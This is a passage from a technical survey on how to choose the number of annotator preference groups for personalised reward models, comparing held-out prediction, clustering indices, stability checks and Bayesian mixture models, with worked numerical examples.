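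A third split holds out whole annotators to test whether the groups also describe annotators whose data did not help form them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call this inter-user generalisation, and prediction for known annotators intra-user generalisation. They point out that the original tests of variational preference learning, which infers a hidden variable for each annotator, covered only known annotators.

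If the reward models will serve new people, the developer should choose K by testing on annotators whose data was held out entirely from training. When the test annotators also appear in the training data, their choices there have already settled most of their group memberships, so the test doesn't measure how hard it is to work out which group a new person belongs to. This tends to get harder as K increases.

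### Scoring a new annotator

A held-out annotator has no group yet, so the developer uses a few of their choices to infer one and tests on the others.

1. Fit K reward models and population shares on the training annotators, then freeze them.
2. Set aside a few of the held-out annotator's choices, say five, for calibration.
3. Compute the responsibilities from those choices, with the same formula as in EM.
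4. For each remaining choice, average the K groups' probabilities, weighted by the responsibilities, and take −log of the result.
5. Average the losses within each annotator first and then across annotators, so that prolific annotators don't dominate.

In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite views, each choosing its favoured response with probability 0.8, a correct two-group model does as follows.

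| Calibration choices | Log loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.627 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.568 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.538 | 77% |
| Group known | 0.500 | 80% |

With no calibration choices, the two-group model predicts no better than a single pooled model, so a test that skips step 3 would make K = 1 look sufficient. The developer should calibrate with about as many choices as a new user will supply in practice. To avoid picking a number, the developer can compute the whole-annotator likelihood Lᵢ from the mixture model. The logarithm of Lᵢ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the annotator's choices, where the first is predicted with no calibration, the second after calibrating on the first, and so on.

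The choices used to assign a held-out annotator to a group must be separate from those used to score the model, because otherwise accuracy can rise with K by chance alone. Suppose all annotators choose by coin flip, the K models make unrelated predictions, and the developer gives each annotator the model that best predicts their ten test choices. Apparent accuracy would average 50% with one model, 59% with two and 68% with five, although no model can predict coin flips better than chance.

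*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can depend on knowing which reward function to use. It trains several reward functions on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. A small network called a router weights the functions according to the prompt and a description of what the user wants. The data have no annotator identifiers, so K is the number of kinds of judgement, not the number of groups of people. On nine attributes such as clarity and humor, the best function for each attribute averaged 92.1% accuracy, the router, trained on 50 examples per attribute, reached 82.2%, and a single reward function reached 65.9%. Some of the ten-point gap between the best functions and the router may also come from picking the best of ten functions on test sets of only 53 to 104 pairs.

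The two scores also lead to different choices of K. When Shen and colleagues scored the best function for each attribute, too small a K lowered accuracy, but a larger K did not. However, with a larger K, the router needed more labelled examples to learn which function to use. They suggest merging functions whose predictions correlate strongly on held-out data.

### Repeated prompts and paraphrases

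Random splits leak information when the same question appears more than once. Suppose each annotator answers every question in two phrasings and gives the same answer 90% of the time, but their answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to others. If the developer holds out a random fifth of the comparisons, the training data will contain the other phrasing for about 80% of the test items. A separate model for each annotator could memorize their answers and predict 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the test choices, but it would get only 50% on new questions. The random split would therefore favour as many groups as there are annotators.

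Holding out whole annotators prevents this kind of memorizing, but a group's model can still memorize how its members answer a particular question. Chidambaram and colleagues made 11 versions of each opinion-poll question, used eight for training and kept three for validation and testing. Their 400 test users were new, but other versions of the test questions appeared in training. Gopinadh and colleagues tested on about 15 new raters, who judged the same 20 prompts as the training raters. Both tests measure how well the groups predict new people's answers to familiar questions, which is easier than predicting their answers to new ones.

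The remedy is to hold out both annotators and questions. The developer puts all versions of a question on the same side of the split, calibrates each held-out annotator on training questions, and scores them on held-out questions.

Some datasets make it easy to hold out both annotators and texts. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) uses tweets that people labelled as sexist or not. The English annotators come in 58 blocks of six, and each block labelled its own set of about 57 tweets, so holding out six blocks removes both the people and the texts. One leak remains, because the researchers clustered all 348 annotators by their labels before splitting them. A test annotator's labels therefore helped determine which group's model they were used to test.

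### How many annotators to hold out

More comparisons from the same few people can't make up for a shortage of people. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between measured and true loss that shrinks to zero as the number of annotators grows, but not as each annotator makes more comparisons. The sampling variance of an average loss behaves in the same way. With m annotators and n scored choices each, it is

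(within-annotator variance / n + between-annotator variance) / m.

Suppose a developer compares a two-group model with a three-group model, and the difference in their losses has a standard deviation of 0.3 across one person's choices and 0.05 across people. With 50 annotators and 20 choices each, the standard error of the average difference is 0.012. Collecting ten times as many choices per person lowers it to 0.008, while recruiting four times as many people lowers it to 0.006.

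The bound of Barreto and colleagues is smallest when each comparison in a fixed budget comes from a different annotator. This design doesn't work for choosing K on held-out annotators, because each of them must supply at least one comparison for calibration and another for scoring.

### The smallest K within one standard error

The K with the lowest held-out loss is often larger than necessary, because several values have nearly the same loss and chance determines which is lowest. A common rule is to take the smallest K whose loss is within one standard error of the best. The developer should compute the standard error across annotators, since one person's choices are not independent of each other.

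Here is an invented result for 100 held-out annotators.

| K | Mean log loss | Excess over K = 4 | Standard error of the excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.588 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

If the loss at K = 4 has a standard error of 0.012, the cut-off is 0.600 and the rule selects K = 2. But much of that standard error comes from some annotators being hard to predict with any model. Subtracting the two models' losses for each annotator removes this shared variation. The loss at K = 2 is then two and a half standard errors above the loss at K = 4, so the developer should reject K = 2 and choose K = 3. Using paired differences is usually better when comparing models on the same people.

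Both versions can miss a small group. If a third group makes up 5% of annotators and a separate model for them lowers their loss by 0.10, the average loss over all annotators falls by only 0.005. A random sample of 20 annotators also has a 36% chance of including no one from that group.

### How Chidambaram and colleagues chose K = 4

Chidambaram and colleagues treat K in EM-DPO as a setting to tune on validation data. They recommend extensive preference data from a small, diverse set of users. In their experiments, they generated a validation set from each of the four countries and each of the three personalities. For each set, they measured the accuracy of the best of the K language models and its reward margin in favour of the chosen responses.

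On every group's validation set, the margin either peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it. Accuracy showed no trend as K increased. They concluded that K = 4 was best for both datasets, whatever the mix of groups in the validation data.

The margin is a poor guide because it keeps growing as a model becomes more confident, even when the model is overconfident. Suppose a group chooses A over B 80% of the time. A model with a reward gap of 1.39 matches that rate, with an average margin of 0.83 and a log loss of 0.50. A model with a gap of 5 has a higher average margin, 3.0, but its log loss is 1.01, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each option a 50% chance. Both models have an accuracy of 80%.

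Something similar may have happened in the country data. Weighted by population, EM-DPO's average margin was 1.46, compared with 1.15 for models trained using the true countries, but its accuracy was slightly lower (74.2% compared with 74.8%). Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within the countries. Overconfidence would also explain larger margins without better accuracy, and log loss would help distinguish the two explanations.

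K may still have mattered despite the flat accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%. If one group chooses A 70% of the time and another 90%, a pooled model and two separate models all predict A, so overall accuracy is 80% either way. Separating the groups still lowers the log loss from 0.500 to 0.468.

Taking the best of K models also favours larger values of K. Adding a model to an existing set can never lower the maximum, so a slight rise beyond K = 4 could occur even if the extra groups were not real. The comparison with the K-means baseline has the same problem, because EM-DPO could use the best of four models on each group's data, while the baseline sorted users into two clusters and could use only the better of two.

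K = 4 performed best with both three personalities and four countries, so the method is evidently not a reliable way to count types. K = 4 might still have been the better choice for three personalities if EM had split one type between two models and needed a fourth model to cover the others. Each annotator in that dataset also made only one choice, so the data contained little information about groups.

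The validation data are the bigger obstacle in practice, because a developer who can draw a validation set from every group already knows how many groups there are. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of groups in real validation data can't be observed, and reply that all of their validation sets favoured the same K. That agreement is reassuring only for groups that the validation data include. A developer could instead recruit a random sample of annotators, ask each for several dozen comparisons, and score them after calibration without identifying their groups.

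### Silhouette scores and the gap statistic

Other methods evaluate the clusters without testing the reward models. The developer represents each annotator as a list of numbers, such as estimated reward weights or the average embedding of the responses they preferred. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content.) An algorithm such as K-means then groups the annotators.

The silhouette score compares distances within and between clusters:

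1. For annotator i, compute a(i), the average distance to the other members of their cluster.
2. Compute the average distance to the members of each other cluster, and call the smallest of these b(i).
3. Calculate s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).
4. Average s(i) over all annotators, and choose the K with the highest average.

*Scalable and Distributed Silhouette Approximation* (2026) credits the silhouette formula to Rousseeuw (1987) and notes that it is widely used to choose K. An annotator at an average distance of 0.1 from their own cluster and 0.4 from the nearest other cluster scores 0.75. An annotator alone in a cluster scores 0, by a convention that *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) follows. The silhouette is undefined for K = 1, so it can't show that one group is enough.

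The gap statistic can consider K = 1, because it compares the data with data that have no clusters:

1. For each K, cluster the annotators and compute W, the total squared distance from annotators to their cluster centres.
2. Generate perhaps 50 artificial datasets with points spread evenly over the range of the real data, cluster each one in the same way, and compute its W.
3. The gap is the average of log W over the artificial datasets minus log W for the real data.
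4. Choose the smallest K whose gap is at least the gap at K + 1 minus one standard error, which here reflects the variation among artificial datasets.

In recent studies, these measures often conflict with each other or with the researchers' aims. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clusters Reddit users by models of their behaviour, and *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) clusters 40 participants by learned reward weights. The table also covers the sexism labels of Mohammadi and colleagues and the simulated raters of Gopinadh and colleagues.

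| People, and what described them | K with the best silhouette | K by another measure | K used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 348 English annotators, labelling habits | 3 | – | 3 |
| 390 Spanish annotators, labelling habits | 2 | 3 (spread of labelling rates) | 3 |
| 60 simulated raters, preferred responses | 3 | – | 3 |
| Reddit users, learned behaviour | 2 | 10 (gap statistic) | 5 |
| 40 participants, learned reward weights | 3 | 4 (elbow in the fit) | 3 |

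The Reddit study tried only K = 2 to 10, and the gap statistic gave 10, the largest value tried. The researchers rejected K = 2 as uninformative and chose 5 as a compromise. In the tutoring study, each participant contributed three weight vectors, one from each phase. Vectors from the same person will tend to lie close together, which can make the clusters look tighter than they would if the data came from 40 independent people with one vector each.

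The simulated raters had three built-in groups, and the silhouette correctly picked three, though with a score of only 0.199. Even with the right K, the clustering put many raters in the wrong group. Its adjusted Rand index against the true groups was 0.443, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is what chance would produce.

Mohammadi and colleagues had good reasons to choose three clusters for the Spanish data, although the silhouette was higher at K = 2 (0.465) than at K = 3 (0.349). With two clusters, one included both annotators who called 7% of tweets sexist and annotators who called 89% sexist. Using three reduced the average difference between an annotator's rate and the cluster's mean from 0.099 to 0.059. With four, two clusters had almost the same mean rate.

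They described each annotator by three numbers: the share of tweets labelled sexist, the rate of agreement with the majority, and the entropy of the labels, which measures how evenly someone divides them between yes and no. Entropy is the same for a person who says yes 20% of the time and one who says yes 80% of the time. When the researchers dropped the share labelled sexist, the clusters could no longer separate people who lean towards yes from people who lean towards no. The best Spanish silhouette rose to 0.598 because this change removed the disagreement they wanted to model.

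Both measures can also indicate groups among people who answer at random. In the earlier example, annotators flip a coin on five comparisons. If the developer describes each annotator by their share of concise choices, there are only six possible shares. With K = 6, everyone in a cluster has the same share, so the silhouette is 1, its maximum, and W is zero, which makes the gap infinite. Six reward models would still predict new choices no better than a coin flip.

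*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for using the silhouette to choose K. Its method trains one language model by reinforcement learning and judges each response against past rewards for the same user group, so adding groups does not add models. The task was to predict which film a user would watch next. Accuracy rose as groups were added, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was smallest near K = 20, which was also the best K in a separate silhouette analysis. At very large K, the groups had too little data and performance fell.

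This agreement may be partly a coincidence. Wang and colleagues formed the groups from age, gender and occupation, not from choices. The dataset has 21 occupation codes, which could be why the silhouette peaked near 20.

### Prediction strength and resampling

Stability measures ask whether the same groups appear in different samples. For prediction strength, the developer takes these steps:

1. Split the annotators into two halves and fit K groups to each half separately.
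2. Assign the second half's annotators to the first half's groups as well.
3. For each of the second half's own groups, find the share of pairs of members that the first half's groups also put together.
4. Take the lowest of these shares, and repeat with other random splits to get an average.
5. Choose the largest K with an average above a threshold, often 0.8.

A group of ten annotators contains 45 pairs. If the other half's groups keep nine of the ten together, 36 pairs stay together and the share is 0.80. If they divide the ten into eight and two, 29 pairs stay together and the share is 0.64. Prediction strength is the lowest share across the groups, so one unreliable group is enough to rule out a value of K. With K = 1, prediction strength is always 1.

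Resampling is similar but uses many overlapping samples. The developer repeatedly draws, say, 80% of the annotators and fits K groups to each sample, then computes the adjusted Rand index for each pair of samples on the annotators they share. A K with a high average index gives reproducible groups. None of the studies in the table chose K by either measure.

A reproducible split can still predict new choices worse than one pooled model. With K = 2, hard assignment splits the coin-flipping annotators by the response they happened to pick more often. The same split appears in every sample because resampling people doesn't change what each person chose, so both stability measures are close to 1. On new choices, the groups' spurious rates of 69% and 31% give a log loss of 0.769, which is worse than the pooled model's 0.693.

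The developer can catch this by splitting each annotator's comparisons into two halves and grouping the annotators separately on each. Annotators with real preferences mostly land in the same group both times, while those who answer at random do so only at the rate expected by chance.

The stability check fails when the groups reflect which prompts people saw. Suppose half of the annotators judge programming answers, the other half judge medical answers, and everyone wants the same things. If the developer describes annotators by the average embedding of their preferred responses, as Gopinadh and colleagues did, the two halves form tight, well-separated clusters with a high silhouette score. Resampling people or comparisons gives the same split. Each reward model then trains on only half of the data, even though the two groups' preferences don't differ.

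*Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) shows how well the silhouette detects content. It clusters text embeddings from computers that train on four different tasks, and the score clearly peaks at K = 4. The paper aims to find tasks, but a developer looking for preference groups could get the same result and mistake the tasks for preference groups. Mohammadi and colleagues left content out of their annotator descriptions because each block of annotators labelled different tweets, so clustering on content would have recovered the blocks.

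To check for this problem, the developer can try to predict each annotator's group from which prompts they judged, ignoring their choices. If the prediction works, the developer needs to test the groups on prompts that members of every group have judged.

### A procedure for choosing K

The steps below use held-out prediction to choose K and stability as a check.

1. Reserve a random set of annotators for a final test. Put all versions of each prompt together, and hold out some prompts as well.
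2. Divide the remaining annotators into five equal parts. Each part takes a turn as validation data while the other four train the models.
3. For every K from 1 up to the most groups the team could maintain, fit the model from at least five random starts. Keep the start with the highest training likelihood or, for neural networks that stop training early, the lowest loss on a few extra annotators set aside from the training data.
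4. Calibrate each validation annotator on a few choices about training prompts, and compute their log loss on held-out prompts.
5. Take the smallest K within one standard error of the best, using differences for the same annotators.
6. Assign validation annotators to the groups of the next larger K, using only their calibration choices, and compare the two models' losses within each of those groups. If a small group gains a lot and does so in most of the five parts, the larger K may be worth having despite the rule in step 5.
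7. Refit the chosen K with annotators assigned to groups at random. Check too that the real groups reappear when each annotator's comparisons are split in half, and that prompts alone don't predict them.
8. Run the final test once, and report the chosen K and K = 1 side by side, on average and for each group.

If results from different starts at the same K differ more than the best results for neighbouring values of K do, the search is too unreliable to tell those values apart, and the developer needs more starts.

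Random assignment is a useful control because extra models or extra training can improve a score even when the groups aren't real. When Wang and colleagues assigned users to ten groups at random, the gain from grouping disappeared. As they randomized more of the group labels, performance fell gradually to that of the ordinary method.

The full procedure takes a lot of compute for language models. At the training times that Chidambaram and colleagues report, testing K from 1 to 5 with five-way validation and only three starts would take about 11 days on eight H100 processors. A single split into training and validation annotators would take a little over two days. Choosing K with linear rewards on a frozen language model's features and training full models only for the chosen K and for K = 1 takes much less compute, although the linear rewards may miss some disagreements.

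Results for each group matter because an overall result can look good even when the models for individual groups are poor. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a language model for each of three groups and combined the models by majority vote. With one training method, the vote agreed with the annotators' majority on 86.6% of the English tweets. But the model for the group least inclined to see sexism labeled 1.5% of tweets sexist, while that group's members labeled 21.5% sexist on average. The model for the most inclined group labeled 95.3% sexist, compared with its members' average of 63.5%. These opposite errors largely cancelled out in the vote.

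A group's score is unreliable if the group has too few annotators. The English test set had 36 annotators and, judging by the label counts, only three belonged to the smallest group. Comparing the worst-served group across values of K is also misleading, because the groups change with K. Step 6 avoids this by scoring both models on the same annotators.

The K = 1 baseline's accuracy also needs to be broken down by group. Shashidhar and colleagues report their pooled model's accuracy, 52.1%, only over all workers. If it were 53.5% in the first group and 50.7% in the second, the pooled model would have been more accurate for the first group than that group's own model, which scored 53.2%.

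The baseline should also differ from the other models only in K. Wang and colleagues' single-group version keeps the same running record of past rewards as their ten-group version, so the improvement from one group to ten comes from the grouping. The ordinary method keeps no such record, so comparing ten groups only with that method would not have separated the effect of the grouping from the effect of the record.

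## Bayesian models that infer the number of groups

The methods above fit a separate model for each candidate K and then compare the fits. A Bayesian mixture can instead infer K along with the rewards and the group shares. The developer specifies how plausible each grouping of annotators is before seeing any choices, and the fitted model gives a probability for each K.

### The Dirichlet process mixture

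The most popular model of this kind, the Dirichlet process mixture, has no upper limit on the number of groups. It assigns annotators to groups one at a time. When n annotators already have groups, the next annotator

- joins an existing group of nₖ members with probability nₖ / (n + α), or
- opens a new group with probability α / (n + α).

Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after diners who choose between occupied tables and an empty one. The rule favours groups that are already large, as Lumbreras, Velcin and colleagues note in *Non-parametric clustering over user features and latent behavioral functions* (2016). The model draws each new group's reward function from a prior distribution. The order in which annotators arrive does not affect the probability of the final grouping.

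The developer chooses the constant α, the concentration parameter. Before any data, the expected number of groups among N annotators is

α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + N − 1).

| α | Expected groups, 500 annotators | Expected groups, 5,000 annotators | Probability that all 500 share one group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 23.6 | 35.1 | practically 0 |

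A developer who picks α = 1 as a neutral default has already assumed that there are probably several groups. The expected number of groups grows with the logarithm of the number of annotators, so recruiting ten times as many people raises it by about 2.3α.

### From sampled groupings to a distribution over K

Five hundred annotators can form far too many groupings for a computer to check them all. Instead, it draws a long series of groupings, in which each one appears in proportion to its probability given the data. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, describe a standard procedure:

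1. Put all the annotators in one group.
2. Take one annotator out of their group.
3. Give each existing group a weight equal to its size times the probability of this annotator's choices, given the choices of the group's other members.
4. Give a new group a weight equal to α times the average probability of these choices over all the reward functions in the prior.
5. Pick a group at random in proportion to the weights, and repeat from step 2 with the next annotator.
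6. After many rounds through all the annotators, discard the early rounds and keep the groupings from the rest.

Suppose the other 499 annotators form group A, with 300 members, and group B, with 199. On five contested pairs, A's members choose A's side with probability 0.8 and B's members with probability 0.2. The next annotator sides with A on four of the five pairs. Those choices have probability 0.082 in A and 0.0013 in B. In a new group, where every probability of choosing A's side is assumed equally likely, their average probability is 1/30. Multiplying each probability by the group's size, or by α = 1 for a new group, gives weights of 24.6 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.03 for a new group. The annotator therefore joins A with probability 98.8%, B with 1.0% and a new group with 0.13%.

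If 70% of the sampled groupings have three groups, the probability of K = 3 is 70%. To see which annotators belong together, the developer computes, for each pair, the share of samples that put both in the same group. The table of these shares is called a co-clustering matrix. It is more useful than a list of group labels because a group can disappear during sampling and come back later under a new label.

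### Why the inferred number can stay too high

Miller and Harrison (2013) prove in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that, in a Dirichlet process mixture with fixed α, the probability of the correct number of groups does not approach 1 as annotators are added, if the data come from a finite number of groups. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry choices when all annotators judge the same pairs.

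The errors come mainly from tiny extra groups. In the example above, each annotator has about a 0.1% chance of opening a new group, but the sampler repeats that draw for all 500 annotators in every round. Doubling the number of annotators roughly halves each person's chance, so one-person groups keep appearing at about the same rate.

When all N annotators really belong to one group, the size of the effect can be estimated from the odds of splitting off a single annotator. Before any data, the odds of separating a particular annotator, rather than keeping everyone together, are α/(N − 1). Observing that annotator's choices multiplies these odds by the average probability of the choices under the prior, divided by their probability in the shared group. This ratio averages 1 across annotators, so the odds summed over all N annotators are about α. With α = 1, the probability of K = 1 therefore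 cannot settle above 50%, however many people the developer recruits. With α = 0.1, the limit is 91%.

Predictions remain good because the extra groups are small. A new annotator has only about a 1 in 500 chance of joining a one-person group, so that group's reward function barely changes the predictions. Miller and Harrison cite strong results showing that the model's overall probabilities converge to the true ones, and they attribute the problem to using the model to count groups, which it is not suited to do.

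But a developer who trains a reward model for each group would train some of them on one person's choices. Many researchers ignore very small groups. Miller and Harrison say it is an open question whether this recovers the true number of groups, and it would also remove real minorities. Ramírez-Hassan and López-Vera (2021), in *Semi-parametric estimation of the EASI model*, used a Dirichlet process to look for differences in taste among Colombian households that income and other observed variables do not explain. They found four groups, with 95% of the sample in one of them. Such results are hard to interpret, because the other three groups could be unusual households or small extra groups that the model tends to produce.

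*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) points out that one of the theorem's two main conditions concerns only the prior on groupings. This suggests changing the prior, which statisticians have tried in several ways.

### An explicit prior on K

In a mixture of finite mixtures, the developer gives each K a prior probability. The model draws K, divides the population at random into K groups, and draws a reward function for each group. Miller and Harrison show that this model has its own version of the seating rule, so samplers for Dirichlet processes need only small changes to work with it.

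The main difference from a Dirichlet process is that the weight of a new group shrinks as more annotators arrive, instead of staying at α. Suppose two groups already have members, all ways of dividing the population among the groups are equally likely a priori, and each additional group makes the total number of groups 10% less probable. A new group then has a weight of about 0.011 with 500 annotators and 0.001 with 5,000.

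The two models also assign different prior probabilities to group sizes. If 500 annotators form two groups, the Dirichlet process gives a 43% prior probability that the smaller one has ten members or fewer, while the finite model, with all size splits equally likely, gives 4%. The lower probability protects against spurious tiny groups, but it also means that detecting a real group of ten requires stronger evidence.

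Miller (2022), in *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, proves that the probability of the true K approaches 1 for almost all possible sets of shares and rewards. The proof requires that the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind and that the mixture is identifiable, which for annotators means enough comparisons per person. The exceptions have measure zero, but a developer cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular population is one of them.

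With limited data, the posterior may be spread over many values of K. Miller and Harrison modeled the velocities of 82 galaxies, a standard test for mixture models, and gave every K from 1 to 30 the same prior probability. No single K had a posterior probability above 19%, and K = 3 to 9 together had about 92%. A spread like this is a good reason for a developer not to treat any one K as established.

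### Oversized mixtures

A developer can also fit a finite mixture with more groups than necessary, say ten, and count how many end up with members. This works only if the prior on the group shares favours uneven divisions. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameter e₀. A smaller e₀ puts more probability on divisions in which some shares are close to zero.

*Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) describes the main theoretical result, which Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen proved in 2011. If e₀ is below d/2, where d is the number of parameters per group, the total share of the spare groups shrinks to zero as the data grow. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) explains that if e₀ is above d/2, two or more groups tend to become copies of each other and keep substantial shares. For a reward with 50 coefficients, the threshold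 is 25, so even e₀ = 1, which makes all divisions equally likely, is well below it.

But the theorem is about the spare groups' share of annotators, and even a tiny share can include people. For N annotators, that share shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If it equalled 1/√N, the spare groups would have about 22 of 500 annotators and 71 of 5,000. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* warns that spare groups can't be distinguished from real ones unless their shares are close enough to zero, and looks for smaller values of e₀ that leave them empty. *From here to infinity* (2017) fitted ten-group mixtures with priors of this kind to several datasets and found between one and four occupied groups. The value of e₀ still affects results in samples of ordinary size, so a developer should try several values.

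### A prior on α

Another possible solution is to let α fall towards zero, which should eliminate spurious outsiders if their odds are about α, as in the calculation for a single true group. Many researchers already give α a prior distribution and estimate it along with everything else. Miller and Harrison conjectured that the inferred number of groups could still be wrong, but *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that it converges to the true number in some cases where a fixed α fails.

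Their proof for several groups assumes that no observation could come from more than one group. Annotator groups do not meet this condition, because under the Bradley-Terry model every choice is possible in every group.

Convergence is also likely to be slow. If there is one true group and the prior on α is flat between 0 and 1, the estimate of α is about 0.15 with 500 annotators and still about 0.06 with 5 million. Miller and Harrison ran a simulation with three groups and up to 1,000 observations. The model with a prior on α still produced small extra groups, while the model with an explicit prior on K gave three.

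### When no group fits its members exactly

The guarantees above assume that each group follows the model exactly. Real members of a group will differ a little, and the model can describe such differences only by adding groups. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that even the slightest mismatch can make the posterior probability of every finite K go to zero as the data grow. If the prior sets a maximum K, the probability usually concentrates at that maximum.

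The theorem applies when no finite number of groups reproduces the data exactly but more groups always bring the model closer. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in gene expression data. At each sample size, there seemed to be little uncertainty about the number of groups, but the inferred number rose with the sample size. BIC behaves similarly when preferences vary continuously.

When each annotator gives only a few judgments, the model might settle on a small number of groups even though preferences vary continuously. For example, if everyone judges one pair five times, three groups can reproduce the results of any population, so a fourth is never needed. A developer can fit the model to 250, 500 and 1,000 annotators to see whether the number of groups, K, keeps rising. A rise could mean that preferences vary continuously, or that the larger sample revealed a real small group. To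 help distinguish these, the developer can check who the new group's members are and whether its model predicts their held-out choices better.

The inferred number of groups also depends on the prior on reward functions. Miller and Harrison warn that a very wide prior favours fewer groups, even though it may look cautious. In the example with four choices out of five on A's side, the average probability of those choices under a new group was 1/30. It falls to about 1/100 if the prior on the reward gap is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, because most gaps drawn from that prior predict nearly unanimous choices. A new group then starts with less than a third of its previous weight. Miller recommends "extreme skepticism" towards any inference about the number of groups.

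### A Dirichlet process for rankings

Zuccato and colleagues tested a Dirichlet process mixture directly on preference data. Each group in their model has a consensus ranking ρ of n items, and the probability that a member has ranking R is proportional to

exp(−θ d(R, ρ) / n).

Here d is the distance between two rankings, and θ measures how closely members follow the consensus. One choice for d is the footrule distance, which adds up how many places each item has moved. With three items and θ = 3, a member has the consensus ranking with probability 75%. The two rankings that swap neighbouring items each have probability 10%, and the other three each have probability 1.4%.

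When people give only pairwise comparisons, the sampler fills in a complete ranking for each person, consistent with all of that person's comparisons. This is possible only if nobody's answers form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The model also ranks a fixed list of items and cannot score a new response, which a reward model must do.

Zuccato and colleagues simulated the preferences of 100 people over 30 items. A group of 50 had a consensus ranking from item 1 to item 30, a group of 25 had the reverse order, and another 25 ranked items in the second half of the list above those in the first. People ranked only their top eight items on average in 30 of the datasets, and compared about 30 pairs each in another 30. The researchers compared the Dirichlet process with finite mixtures of two to six groups, for which they chose K from an elbow in a plot of within-group distances.

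| Data | Dirichlet process, correct K | Elbow plot, correct K | Elbow plot, unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top eight items | 28 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| About 30 pairs | 26 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

When the Dirichlet process found three groups, it assigned people to them about as accurately as a finite mixture that was given the correct number, three. The average adjusted Rand index for the pairwise data was 0.792 for the Dirichlet process and 0.791 for the finite mixture.

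The researchers set α to only 0.025. With 100 people, this gives a prior probability of 88% to one group and less than 1% to three or more, so the evidence for three groups must have been strong. They estimated a single grouping from the co-clustering matrix instead of counting the groups in each sample, because that count is often too high.

These results show that the method works when the groups differ greatly and the model is exactly right. But elbow plots are a weak baseline, so the results don't establish that the method is the best way to choose K. A comparison with BIC or held-out prediction would have been more informative.

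### The MovieLens test

Zuccato and colleagues then used MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings from one to five. They started with 300 randomly chosen users and the 200 most-rated films, kept the 50 films with the most informative ratings, and removed users who had given too little information. This left 206 people, whose ratings they converted into pairwise comparisons. For each person, they chose two films with different ratings and deleted one rating, so the model had to predict which film the person preferred.

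The Dirichlet process gave about 98% probability to two groups, whereas the elbow plot for the finite mixtures made K = 2, 6 and 8 all look reasonable. The standard method for turning the co-clustering matrix into a single grouping did not find the two groups, so the researchers used two ordinary clustering methods, which disagreed about only eight people. The grouping they kept had one group of 124 people with an average age of 32 and another of 82 people with an average age of 26.

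The Dirichlet process and a finite mixture with K = 2 predicted the hidden preferences almost equally well. Both gave the correct answer a mean probability of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The median was 0.71 for the Dirichlet process and 0.70 for the finite mixture. Because the finite mixture used the same number of groups that the Dirichlet process had found, this result cannot show whether two was a better choice than one, six or eight.

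The prior also favoured a small K. The researchers set α to 0.007, which gives a 96% prior probability that all 206 people belong to one group. Compared with α = 1, this divides the prior odds of each additional group by 143, equivalent to a penalty of about five log-likelihood units. But the prior on consensus rankings may matter more, because it treats all possible orders of 50 films as equally likely. A group whose data determine one exact order is therefore penalised by about 148 units. MovieLens users rated only some of the films, so the actual penalty was probably smaller. Runs with larger values of α would show how much the result depends on that setting.

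### Learning several reward functions

For more than a decade, researchers have used Dirichlet processes to infer several reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) describes a method by Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim from 2012–2013. The method sorts demonstrations of a task into groups and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour in each group. The number of reward functions is not known in advance. The method groups demonstrations instead of people, so one person who switches between two ways of working can appear in two groups.

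Lumbreras and colleagues describe another early model that is closer to preference groups, published in 2013 by Ehsan Abbasnejad and others. In it, each community of users shares one utility function, and the number of communities has no fixed limit. The model by Lumbreras and colleagues adds information about the users, such as how often they post in a forum. In simulations, this helped when either the behaviour or the user information was uninformative by itself. A developer could similarly use annotators' backgrounds to group those who have made only a few comparisons, though the groups might then reflect background more than preference.

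Published applications of these models to language-model reward models are hard to find. MaxMin-RLHF, ClusterDPO, EM-DPO and the mixture model of Shen and colleagues all use a fixed K. Liu and colleagues connect disagreement among annotators to hierarchical models and paired-comparison models with random effects, so the statistical tools are familiar to the field.

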